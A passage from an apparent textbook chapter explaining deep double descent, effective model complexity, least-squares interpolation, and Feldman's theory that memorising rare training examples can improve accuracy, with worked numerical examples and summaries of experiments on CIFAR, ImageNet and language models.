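Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same curve in modern networks. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They built versions of ResNet18 whose four blocks have *k*, 2*k*, 4*k* and 8*k* channels, and varied *k* up to the standard value of 64. Before training, they gave each image a 15% chance of a random wrong label, and kept that label throughout. About 7,500 images were therefore mislabelled, and a network could fit them only by memorising them. They trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data, without early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

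As the networks widened, test error fell, rose to a peak around the threshold where they could just fit the training set, and fell again. Without the wrong labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 shrank to a plateau. But a peak appeared even with the original labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in *transformers* (the type of network behind current language models) trained to translate. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise raises the peak and moves it towards larger models, and notes that a peak at the threshold does not always appear.

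Nakkiran's team regard wrong labels as a stand-in for anything in the data that is too hard for the model. Suppose a fixed rule produced the wrong labels, but the rule was too complex for the network to learn. A perfect predictor would make no errors, but the labels would still be noise to the network, and the test error curve would be the same.

They also redefined the horizontal axis. The *effective model complexity* of a training procedure *T* is the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error:

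$$\mathrm{EMC}(T)=\max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}[\text{training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples}]\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The threshold is the point where this number equals the number of training examples. Widening the network is one way to cross it, and training for longer is another. When 20% of the labels were wrong, a large network's test error fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. The test error of a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. A small network's test error kept falling.

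Adding training data can move a model back across the threshold. For some sizes of translation model, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences raised the test loss, because the larger dataset moved the peak to models of that size. *Deep double descent*, OpenAI's summary of the same research, reports that changes that moved the threshold also moved the peak in every case observed. However, the definition is partly a matter of choice, since Nakkiran and colleagues set ε to 0.1 by rule of thumb. They also have no formula for the width of the region around the threshold where performance suffers.

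### One solution at the threshold, many beyond it

Linear regression shows the same peak and second fall in test error, and we can work out the cause exactly in that case. Suppose each example has *p* features and a label that equals a weighted sum of them plus noise. *Least squares* estimates the weights from *n* examples by minimising the squared error. If *p* is smaller than *n*, no set of weights fits all the noisy labels, and the fit averages out much of the noise. If *p* equals *n*, exactly one set of weights fits them all, and if *p* is larger, infinitely many do.

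Two training examples show why the single solution is bad. Let their inputs be (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and let the true weights be (1, 0), so that both labels should be 1. Noise changes the second label to 1.2. The only weights that fit both labels are then (1, 2), which put a weight of 2 on a feature that has no real effect. The inputs differ only in that feature, and only by 0.1, so its weight must be 2 to produce the 0.2 difference between the labels.

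If we add a third feature that also has no real effect, and is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, many sets of weights fit. The one with the smallest norm is about (1, 0.02, 0.20). If the features of new examples are independent and have variance 1, the wrong weights now add 0.04 to the expected squared error instead of 4. The example is contrived, but when there are many extra features, some will usually separate two nearly identical inputs.

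Training finds the small-norm solution even without an explicit penalty on large weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and the smallest-norm solution is the only perfect fit that can be made this way.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the resulting error for large *n* and *p*. (This is the Hastie of the textbook.) Let *g* now stand for the ratio of parameters to examples, *p*/*n*, let *s* be the variance of the noise, and let *r* be the strength of the signal, meaning the sum of the squared true weights. If the features are independent with variance 1, the *excess error*, which is the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise in a new label, approaches

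$$R(g)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s\,g}{1-g} & \text{if } g<1\\[2ex] r\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right)+\dfrac{s}{g-1} & \text{if } g>1\end{cases}$$

With *s* = 1 and *r* = 5, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters per example, *g* | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
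| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The noise column depends on how much the training inputs vary in each direction. If $\lambda_j$ is their variance in direction *j*, that direction contributes $s/(n\lambda_j)$ to the error, so directions with little variation magnify the noise, as the second feature did in the small example. The smallest nonzero variance is about $(1-\sqrt g)^2$, by a standard result about random matrices. It falls from 0.086 at *g* = 0.5 to 0.0026 at *g* = 0.9, then rises to 0.17 at *g* = 2 and 4.7 at *g* = 10.

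The other column grows because the fitted weights must be a combination of the *n* training inputs, which cover only *n* of the *p* dimensions. On average, the weights capture 1/*g* of the signal. At *g* = 10, the model fits almost no noise but misses 90% of the signal.

### What it takes for the largest model to be best

This formula gives a peak and a second fall, but large models don't have the lowest error. Past the threshold, the lowest error is 3.47, at *g* ≈ 1.8. The error then rises towards 5, which is the error of a model that predicts zero for everything. The lowest error overall is at the far left, where there are many examples per parameter.

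This is because the extra features add no information. The formula fixes the total signal at *r* and makes all of it available to the model at every size, so a larger *g* only spreads the same signal over more weights. In practice, however, a wider network can compute things that a narrow one cannot.

Hastie and colleagues therefore also studied models given only some of the relevant features. If those features carry a share $\kappa$ of the signal, the missing part adds $r(1-\kappa)$ to the error directly and also acts as extra label noise. In the formula, *r* becomes $r\kappa$ and *s* becomes $s+r(1-\kappa)$. In one of their examples, the missing share shrinks with model size as $1-\kappa=(1+g)^{-a}$. With *a* = 1 and the same *r* and *s* as before, the excess error is 7.7 at *g* = 0.5, about 36 at 1.1, 6.0 at 2, 4.62 at 5.5 and 4.71 at 10. The best model now has between five and six parameters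 per example, but it is only slightly better than predicting zero, and even larger models are worse.

The error keeps falling only if the features overlap in what they measure. In Hastie's *latent space model*, a few hidden factors determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of those factors. A photograph is roughly like this, since thousands of pixels depend on far fewer facts about the object and the lighting. Adding features averages out the measurement noise. With *d* factors and *p* features, even an ideal predictor misses a share *d*/(*d* + *p*) of the signal. For 20 factors, that share is 4.8% with 400 features and 0.5% with 4,000. In this model, excess error keeps falling after the threshold, so the largest model has the lowest excess error.

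All these calculations use features fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own. The team note that the calculations correspond closely to neural networks only when training barely changes the weights.

### Objections to the curve

Regularisation can remove the peak. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty, λ times the squared norm of the weights, to the average squared error. In the simplest model, Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty is λ = *sg*/*r*. The excess error at the five sizes in the table is then 0.74, 1.59, 1.98, 3.11 and 4.59, with neither a peak nor a second fall. Choosing λ by *cross-validation*, which tests the model on examples held out of training, works equally well in large samples and doesn't require knowing *s* and *r*.

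Deep networks behave similarly. Nakkiran and colleagues report that stopping training at the best moment removes most of the peaks in their experiments, although ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 kept its peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical relevance of double descent because early stopping usually removes the peak. It also points out that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not show the curve.

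However, even when good regularisation removes the peak, the largest model may still be the most accurate. In the latent space model, the error under the best penalty falls steadily as features are added. For very large models, the best penalty approaches zero because the noise in the features already acts as a penalty.

Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that the curve comes from plotting two different changes, one after the other, on the same axis. Belkin's team, for example, experimented with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Up to the threshold, they made the trees larger, which lets them fit the training data more closely. After that they added more trees, which makes the average smoother. Together, the two changes produce a rise in test error followed by a fall. Something similar happens in linear regression. Below the threshold, each new feature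 adds a dimension in which the model can fit the data. Above it, the number of fitted dimensions stays at *n*, and new features only change which solution has the smallest norm.

This is a good reason not to treat parameter count as a measure of complexity. It matters less to someone choosing a network's width, who has only that setting to change and may still find that test error peaks as the width grows, as Nakkiran's experiments showed.

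Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the curve but denies that it needs a new theory. Physicists had described the pattern some three decades earlier, and it occurs in linear models. In his account, large networks have a *soft inductive bias*: they can represent almost any function, but training favours simple functions among those that fit. Older theory already covers this case. In a basic version, if a code chosen before seeing the data can describe the trained model in *L* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

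$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap between training and test error of 26 percentage points for a model that takes 10,000 bits to describe, but only 8 points for one that takes 1,000. Wilson explains the second fall in test error by arguing that larger models reach a similar training error and can be more compressible.

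The disagreement is partly about novelty, since Belkin and colleagues also appealed to a preference for simple solutions, which they compared to Occam's razor. An upper bound of this kind explains how a huge model can generalise, but it does not by itself predict where test error will peak or explain why training should arrive at a compressible solution.

### Measuring capacity directly

More recent experiments give the threshold a more concrete meaning by measuring how much a network can store. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings of bits, where there is nothing to learn except the strings. GPT-style models stored about 3.64 bits per parameter. Double descent began exactly where the dataset's size in bits exceeded the model's capacity. On ordinary text, models memorised until they reached their capacity and then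 began to learn reusable patterns.

By that figure, a model with a billion parameters can store about 455 megabytes. The team extrapolate that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average text was in the training set. Even models considered large may therefore be on the data-rich side of the threshold in pre-training. By contrast, the MultiNLI labels used in fine-tuning contain at most about 327,000 bits, roughly a ten-thousandth of what a billion-parameter model could store if the same figure applied.

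The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and measured 0.78 bits per parameter for its transformers. To memorise 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a model would need about 46,000 parameters at the higher rate and 212,000 at the lower one. The paper describes its measurements as the storage its models achieved, which the architecture might exceed with different training.

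Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, asked how wide an image network must be to fit random labels. They trained convolutional networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, for up to 100 passes. The required width grew roughly as a power of the number of images, with an exponent between about 0.35 and 0.48. With an exponent of 0.4, fitting sixteen times as many images takes a network about three times as wide, which has about nine times as many parameters because the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. Narrower networks could fit the true labels, so the required width depends on the labels as well as on the number of images. These estimates are rough because each setting was run only once, and some of the networks that failed might have succeeded with more training.

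Attri and Guth also tested what happens when many solutions fit, by training 20 networks from different starting points on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed strongly on new ones. Another 20 networks, trained on the true labels, made similar predictions on new images too. The preference for small-norm or simple solutions leads to good predictions only if the data contain a pattern.

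Even where it occurs, double descent is a pattern in average error, so it doesn't show which examples a model gets right. Average error can fall while minority error rises, and Sagawa and colleagues found settings in which worst-group error rises with model size. For a network that predicts from the background, the mismatched Waterbirds images are equivalent to mislabelled examples, and a large enough network can memorise them in the same way.

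## Memorising rare and hard examples, and why it can improve accuracy

Image networks often reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data while getting only 50–80% of new images right, so they must have fitted outliers and wrong labels too. Research on double descent explains how this can be harmless, but not why it would be better than ignoring those examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that fitting them can improve accuracy. If the data contain many rare kinds of example, a learner has to memorise some labels to get close to the lowest possible error.

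These rare kinds form the *long tail* of a dataset. Photographs of birds, for example, vary by species, pose, distance and surroundings. A few combinations are common, but many appear only once in the training set or not at all.

### The memorisation score

Feldman measures memorisation one example at a time. Let *A* be the training procedure, *S* the training set, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example *i*, which has input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. The score is

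$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here *h* is a trained model. Training is partly random, for instance in the starting parameters, so each probability is the share of repeated training runs that get the example right. If networks correctly label a picture of a cormorant in a bamboo forest in 98% of the runs that include it and 15% of the runs that omit it, its score is 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83. A gull at sea scores close to 0 because networks label it correctly either way. An example that a network cannot fit also scores close to 0, so a low score does not always mean the example is easy.

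The average memorisation score over the training set is almost exactly the gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.24.

Computing the scores directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which comes to millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with less computation by training a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the examples. They estimated each example's score as the difference in accuracy on that example between the roughly 70% of networks trained with it and the 30% trained without it. According to their formula, the typical error of a score is below 0.035 with 4,000 networks.

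However, the estimates describe training on a smaller dataset. ResNet50, a 50-layer network, reached 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 70% of the data and about 76% with all of it, so the scores are probably a little higher on average than they would be with the full dataset.

### Why it pays to fit an example seen only once

Suppose the training set contains one picture of a cormorant in a bamboo forest, and the other pictures give no good clue to its label. One example isn't enough to tell whether similar pictures will turn up again or whether its label is correct.

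If pictures similar to a rare training example appear later, a model that fitted the example can get them right, while a model that did not fit it can only guess. If none appear, fitting the example does not reduce accuracy. Fitting a wrong label does harm, but the recorded label is still the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. The lowest expected error therefore comes from fitting every such example, including those that turn out to be useless or wrong.

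The stakes depend on how often a kind seen once will recur. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a kind, meaning the probability that a new example belongs to it. Among *n* training examples, the chance of seeing it exactly once is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. Weighting each possible frequency by this chance gives the expected frequency of a kind seen once:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

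Feldman proves that

$$\text{error of } A\;\ge\;\text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of once-seen examples that } A \text{ leaves unfitted}]$$

If the expected frequency is 1/1,000 and a model fails to fit 100 examples seen only once, its error is at least 10 percentage points above the optimum. This version of the theorem assumes that labels are correct and that all cases of a kind are identical.

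A model can't fit only the rare examples that improve accuracy, as a dataset adapted from one of Feldman's examples shows. In this dataset, 500 kinds of example each have a frequency of one in a thousand, and 500,000 kinds each have a frequency of one in a million, so each group makes up half the data. In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 184 of the more common kinds and 500 of the rarer kinds will appear exactly once. Getting those 184 kinds wrong would add 18.4 percentage points of error, whereas getting the 500 wrong would add only 0.05. But without the frequencies, the learner can't distinguish between the two groups. Each of the 684 examples has a 27% chance of belonging to the more common group, so the learner has to fit them all to avoid the 18.4 points of error.

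Feldman also calculates how much error is added by not memorising rare examples when the data follow a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data in which the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 kinds, 50,000 training examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that guesses on those kinds has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error of about 15%.

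Failing to memorise rare examples barely reduces accuracy if no kinds of example have frequencies near 1/*n*. Much more common kinds have several training examples each, and much rarer ones hardly ever appear again after training.

### Wrong labels and variation within a kind

Label noise reduces the benefit of fitting. Feldman multiplies the cost of leaving an example unfitted by a margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the likeliest alternative. If these are 80% and 10%, the margin is 0.7 and the 10-point cost in the example above falls to 7 points. (The paper's formula takes the minimum of this margin and zero. It must mean the maximum, since otherwise the cost could never be positive.)

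Real examples of a kind also differ from one another, so a network could fit its training pictures without improving on new ones. Fitting helps only if the right answer carries over to new pictures of the same kind. Feldman calls this *coupling* and gives it a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At strength 1, the model's predictions on the training example and on a random new case of its kind have the same distribution. The accuracy lost by not fitting is proportional to $\lambda$, so a strength of 0.5 would halve the 10 points to 5.

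Feldman shows that coupling is strong for nearest-neighbour methods and some linear classifiers when the kinds are well separated, and expects deep networks to behave similarly. But perfect training accuracy does not guarantee strong coupling. A network that memorises the exceptions in Waterbirds but otherwise relies on the background still fails on new images of waterbirds on land.

### What networks lose without the memorised examples

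Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on three image collections: MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of 50,000 scored above 0.25. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where examples vary little and each class has thousands of them. The high-scoring pictures were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images.

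When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet with high memorisation scores and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6 points. The difference is modest, partly because about a third of the random examples were memorised too. The test also measures the value of the examples rather than of memorisation itself, since deleting an image removes any general features the network could have learned from it.

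In a closer test, Feldman and Zhang looked for individual training examples that improve accuracy on individual test examples. The *influence* of a training example on a test example is the accuracy on the test example when the training example is included in training, minus the accuracy when it is left out. They estimated influence from the same networks and selected same-class pairs in which the influence was at least 0.15 and the training example's memorisation score was at least 0.25.

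| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched train–test pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test examples in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test examples matched to one training example only | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the matched test examples depend strongly on just one training example, as the long-tail argument predicts. On CIFAR-100, removing the matched training examples, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 matched test examples fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.4 points of the overall drop. The removed pictures had therefore improved accuracy almost entirely on a few similar test pictures.

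Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which were a particular problem in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those contained similar-looking pictures from different series. The selection of pairs is fairly stable, since two separate estimates, each from 2,000 networks, gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs on CIFAR-100, with about 82% in common.

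To save computing time, Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all the data, keeping its internal features, and retraining only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 examples then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. Most of the memorisation had happened in the earlier layers, which had placed the unusual examples close to others of their class.

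In 2017, before Feldman's paper, Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks do not need to memorise, because several regularisation methods had made networks worse at fitting random labels without much effect on test accuracy with true labels. Feldman replied that nearly all of those networks had still memorised a great deal, since they fitted the true training labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% test accuracy. Only two methods stopped slightly short of a perfect fit, at about 97% training accuracy, and with those, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

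He also cites results for *differential privacy*, a family of training methods that limit how much any single example can change the model. Networks trained this way reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same networks without the restriction. The noise these methods add to training may cause some of the drop in accuracy, so the results are only indirect evidence.

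### Sentences with misleading words

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, looked for the same pattern in language. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a six-layer language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to sort questions and answers by topic. Retraining thousands of models would have been expensive, so they used a mathematical approximation called *self-influence*:

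$$M(x,y)=-\nabla_\theta P(y\mid x)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x,y)$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell$ estimates how the parameters would move if training gave the example slightly less weight. Multiplying by the formula's first factor gives the estimated change in the probability of the recorded label.

The sentiment dataset has labels for individual phrases, which gave Zheng and Jiang a numerical measure of how typical a sentence is.

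| Average share of positive phrases | In negative sentences | In positive sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 10% | 35.8% | 74.0% |
| All | 23.2% | 86.4% |
| Least memorised 10% | 14.9% | 94.5% |

One of the most memorised negative sentences calls a film "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking". A model that counted positive words would probably misclassify it. Such sentences resemble the minority groups in the shortcut datasets. Zheng and Jiang also traced the memorisation scores to parts of the input, and found that the parts needing the most memorisation tended to be ones that usually appear with the opposite label.

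On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. Zheng and Jiang trained only the last two layers and the output layer, which limited how much the models could memorise. Their memorisation score approximates the effect of leaving an example out from a small change in that example's weight, and may not match the true effect.

### Combining rare features

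In Feldman's theory, a memorised example helps only with new cases of the same kind. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, showed that it can also help with feature combinations that never occurred in training. They began with linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of the features present. Some features are common, and others appear once or not at all.

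Suppose many examples have fixed a common feature's weight at 2. One training example contains this feature and rare feature A, and its label is 5, so a model that fits it exactly must give A a weight of 3. Another example contains the common feature and rare feature B, and its label is 1, so B must have a weight of −1. For a new example with all three features, the model predicts 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, although no training example contained both A and B. Any noise in the two training labels carries over into the weights of A and B, and so into the prediction. The error on a new example therefore grows roughly in proportion to the noise variance and the number of features it contains that appeared in only one training example. The proof relies on most training examples containing at most one rare feature, since otherwise the model could not separate the rare features' weights.

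Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on sums of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but they also chose ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared once in the training data. The test sums included two of these characters, a combination absent from training. The table compares ordinary training with training under a strong penalty on large weights.

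| How the network handles the three images | Test loss, no penalty | Test loss, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, combines them in one layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, combines them in two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer on | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without the penalty, all the networks reached a training loss of at most 0.0023, so the one that mixed the images had also memorised its training data. However, it could not reuse what it had memorised, and memorisation helped only when the architecture kept the three images separate.

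The evidence has some gaps. The test used the same ten character images as the training data, so the networks did not have to recognise new drawings. A strong weight penalty may also harm a network in ways other than preventing memorisation. Zhou and colleagues point out that memorisation can hurt when a rare feature has a wrong label or a spurious correlation with other features.

### How the scores change with network size

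These experiments compare models with and without certain examples, or with and without a penalty. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) instead varied the size of the network. They trained ResNets with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100 and MobileNets of five sizes on ImageNet, and estimated memorisation scores with Feldman and Zhang's method, using 400 random subsets.

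On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Deeper networks were more accurate both on examples in their training set and on examples left out of it. Up to 20 layers, accuracy grew faster on the included examples. Beyond that depth, accuracy on the included examples was already close to 100%, so only accuracy on the left-out examples could improve, and the gap narrowed. On ImageNet, none of the networks fitted all their training examples, and the average score rose throughout.

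Larger networks had more examples with memorisation scores near 0 and more with scores near 1, a split that the average score doesn't show. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 examples by how their scores changed with depth, using two thresholds below which they treated a change as no change.

| Change in score as networks get deeper | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
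| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

These counts don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that larger models memorise most examples less. Even if we include examples whose scores rise and then fall, the total is 46% at one threshold and 29% at the other. The categories are also rough. About 120 of the 400 networks had not seen a given example, so if those networks get it right half the time, chance alone gives its score a standard error of nearly 0.05.

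Judging by the pictures, the examples with constant scores were mostly easy ones that no network had to memorise. Those whose scores fell, or rose and then fell, were hard but correctly labelled. Those whose scores rose were often mislabelled or showed more than one object, such as a picture in the sunflower class that also contained a bee.

Made-up numbers show how such patterns can arise. Suppose a small network correctly labels an unusual sunflower in 40% of runs when the picture is in its training data and 20% when it isn't, a medium network in 100% and 40%, and a large one in 100% and 85%. The score rises from 0.20 to 0.60, then falls to 0.15 because the large network has learned enough about sunflowers to recognise this one without training on it. For a picture of a bee labelled "sunflower", the score rises towards 1 as networks get better at recognising bees, because they become less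 likely to predict "sunflower" unless they have memorised that label. A high score in a large network can therefore result from good generalisation that conflicts with the label.

Which examples belong to the long tail therefore depends on the model. Lukasik and colleagues note that an example may need memorising at one model size and not at another. They also tested two substitutes for the score that need less compute, and that earlier work had found to correlate with it or with a closely related score. Neither showed the split between scores near 0 and near 1. Self-influence was not one of the two, but the result is a reason to be careful with any substitute.

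### Distillation and memorisation

Lukasik and colleagues also examined *distillation*, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Students of a 110-layer teacher had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy than the same networks trained directly on the labels. Their memorisation scores were also lower on average. Scores fell most for the examples that the label-trained networks had memorised most, and the reduction was larger when the teacher was much bigger than the student.

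In a 32-layer student, 97.2% of the examples whose scores fell were of the type whose scores rise with network size. That type makes up only 17.5% of the dataset and contains many ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a distilled student has more capacity left for easier examples because it uses less on this type. The counts fit that explanation, but the experiment did not measure how the student used its capacity. The experiment also used image networks, and distilled language models may lose other things.

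### Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled examples

A high memorisation score can belong to three kinds of hard example, and fitting them has different effects.

*Rare but valid* examples have correct labels and belong to kinds that may recur. These are the examples that improve a larger model's accuracy when it fits them, provided that the kind does recur and the same answer applies to the new cases. With still more capacity, the model may learn a general pattern that covers them instead of memorising them.

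*Ambiguous* examples have more than one defensible label. Feldman's model excludes them by assuming that the kinds do not overlap and that each has a single label. Suppose people label one kind of picture "bee" 60% of the time and "sunflower" 40% of the time. A model that has seen one such picture and copies its label will agree with the next person's label 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always answers "bee" will agree 60% of the time. If the other training data are enough to show that "bee" is more likely, copying a single label makes the model less accurate.

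Fitting mislabelled examples has no benefit of its own. When such an example is the only one of its kind, fitting it is a drawback of the policy that also fits valid rare examples. When the training set has many correctly labelled examples of the same kind, the network can learn the right label from them, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong one is then unnecessary and can be harmful. However, some errors are systematic. The mislabelled landbird species in Waterbirds have the same wrong label in the test set, so a network that fits those labels scores better on the benchmark without being any more correct.

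The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. If a kind of example becomes ten times as common after deployment, fitting its one training example improves accuracy ten times as much, and if the kind disappears, fitting it has no benefit. The bound depends on which examples a model fits, not on its number of parameters, so under this theory any advantage of size comes from fitting examples that a smaller model leaves out, or from better coupling.

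A model that cannot memorise freely loses more accuracy on some groups than on others. Feldman calculated the loss for a learner whose memorisation score cannot exceed 0.5, as a simplified picture of what regularisation or compression might do. He assumed ten classes, correct labels, a Zipf distribution, and labels that a learner cannot predict from other kinds of example.

| Kinds in the group | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error with scores capped at 0.5 |
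|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If groups like those in the first two rows share a dataset, the cap reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. If the dataset instead combines groups like those in the first and third rows, both have 50,000 examples, but the more varied group still loses about twice as much accuracy.

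## How common cases crowd rare ones out of small models

Feldman assumed a cap on memorisation and calculated how much it would harm different groups. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how ordinary training can impose such a cap on a small network. In their account, common and rare tasks compete for the same neurons, and a small network can fail to learn a rare task that it would have learned if trained on that task alone.

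### A floor that more data cannot lower

*Scaling laws* are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes. Huang and colleagues start from a standard one for language models, which gives the average loss of a model with *P* parameters after training on *D* tokens of text:

$$L(P,D)=L_0+\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable, and the other constants are estimated from experiments. With unlimited data, the last term disappears but $A/P^{\alpha}$ remains, so more data cannot take a small model's loss below $L_0 + A/P^{\alpha}$.

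A larger model can get below that floor with a limited amount of data. Suppose its developers divide their computing budget between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. The data term is then $\alpha/\beta$ times the size term, and the larger model beats the small model's floor if it is bigger by a factor of more than

$$\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With the exponents that Huang's team use, 0.46 for size and 0.51 for data, the factor is about four. If both exponents were 0.35, it would be about seven. (The paper gives the loss under the best division of the budget a separate exponent of 0.34, and bases its argument on the difference from 0.46. Under the paper's own formula the two exponents are equal, but the conclusion still follows.)

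The floor on a small model's loss is partly an assumption. Any formula with a separate term for model size implies such a floor, and nobody can train a model on unlimited data to check. Huang and colleagues note that power laws need not hold in the limit. The formula also describes only the average loss, so it can't show whether a small model is slightly worse at everything or fails completely on rare text.

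### Neurons go to the most useful features

Huang and colleagues built a setting simple enough to solve exactly, to find out which part of the data a small model fails to learn. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and a *feature* is a weighted sum of them. The training data mix examples from several tasks. For each task, the model must output the values of that task's features, and no two tasks share a feature. A feature's *strength* is the squared error caused by leaving it out of the answer.

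The network first compresses the input into *N* numbers, one per neuron, and all tasks have to share these. A separate output layer for each task then computes the answer. Every example comes with the name of its task, so the network doesn't have to work that out. If task *k* has frequency $f_k$ and its *j*-th feature has strength $s_{k,j}$, leaving out that feature adds the following amount to the average loss:

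$$u_{k,j}=f_k\,s_{k,j}$$

This is the feature's *utility*. The lowest average loss comes from keeping the *N* features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

For example, suppose a common task has a frequency of 0.92 and a rare one has a frequency of 0.08, and each has four features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058, and the rare task's first two features have utilities of 0.08 and 0.02. The table shows which feature each extra neuron adds, and how much of each task's total strength the network still misses.

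| Width | Feature added | Utility | Missed, common task | Missed, rare task | Missed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common, first | 0.92 | 29.8% | 100% | 35.4% |
| 2 | common, second | 0.23 | 12.2% | 100% | 19.2% |
| 3 | common, third | 0.102 | 4.4% | 100% | 12.0% |
| 4 | rare, first | 0.08 | 4.4% | 29.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | common, fourth | 0.058 | 0% | 29.8% | 2.4% |
| 6 | rare, second | 0.02 | 0% | 12.2% | 1.0% |

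At width 3, the network has learned nothing about the rare task, although its average performance looks good. The same network would learn three of the rare task's four features if it were trained on that task alone. It would also learn the rare task's first feature, in place of the common task's third, if the rare task made up more than 10% of the examples instead of 8%.

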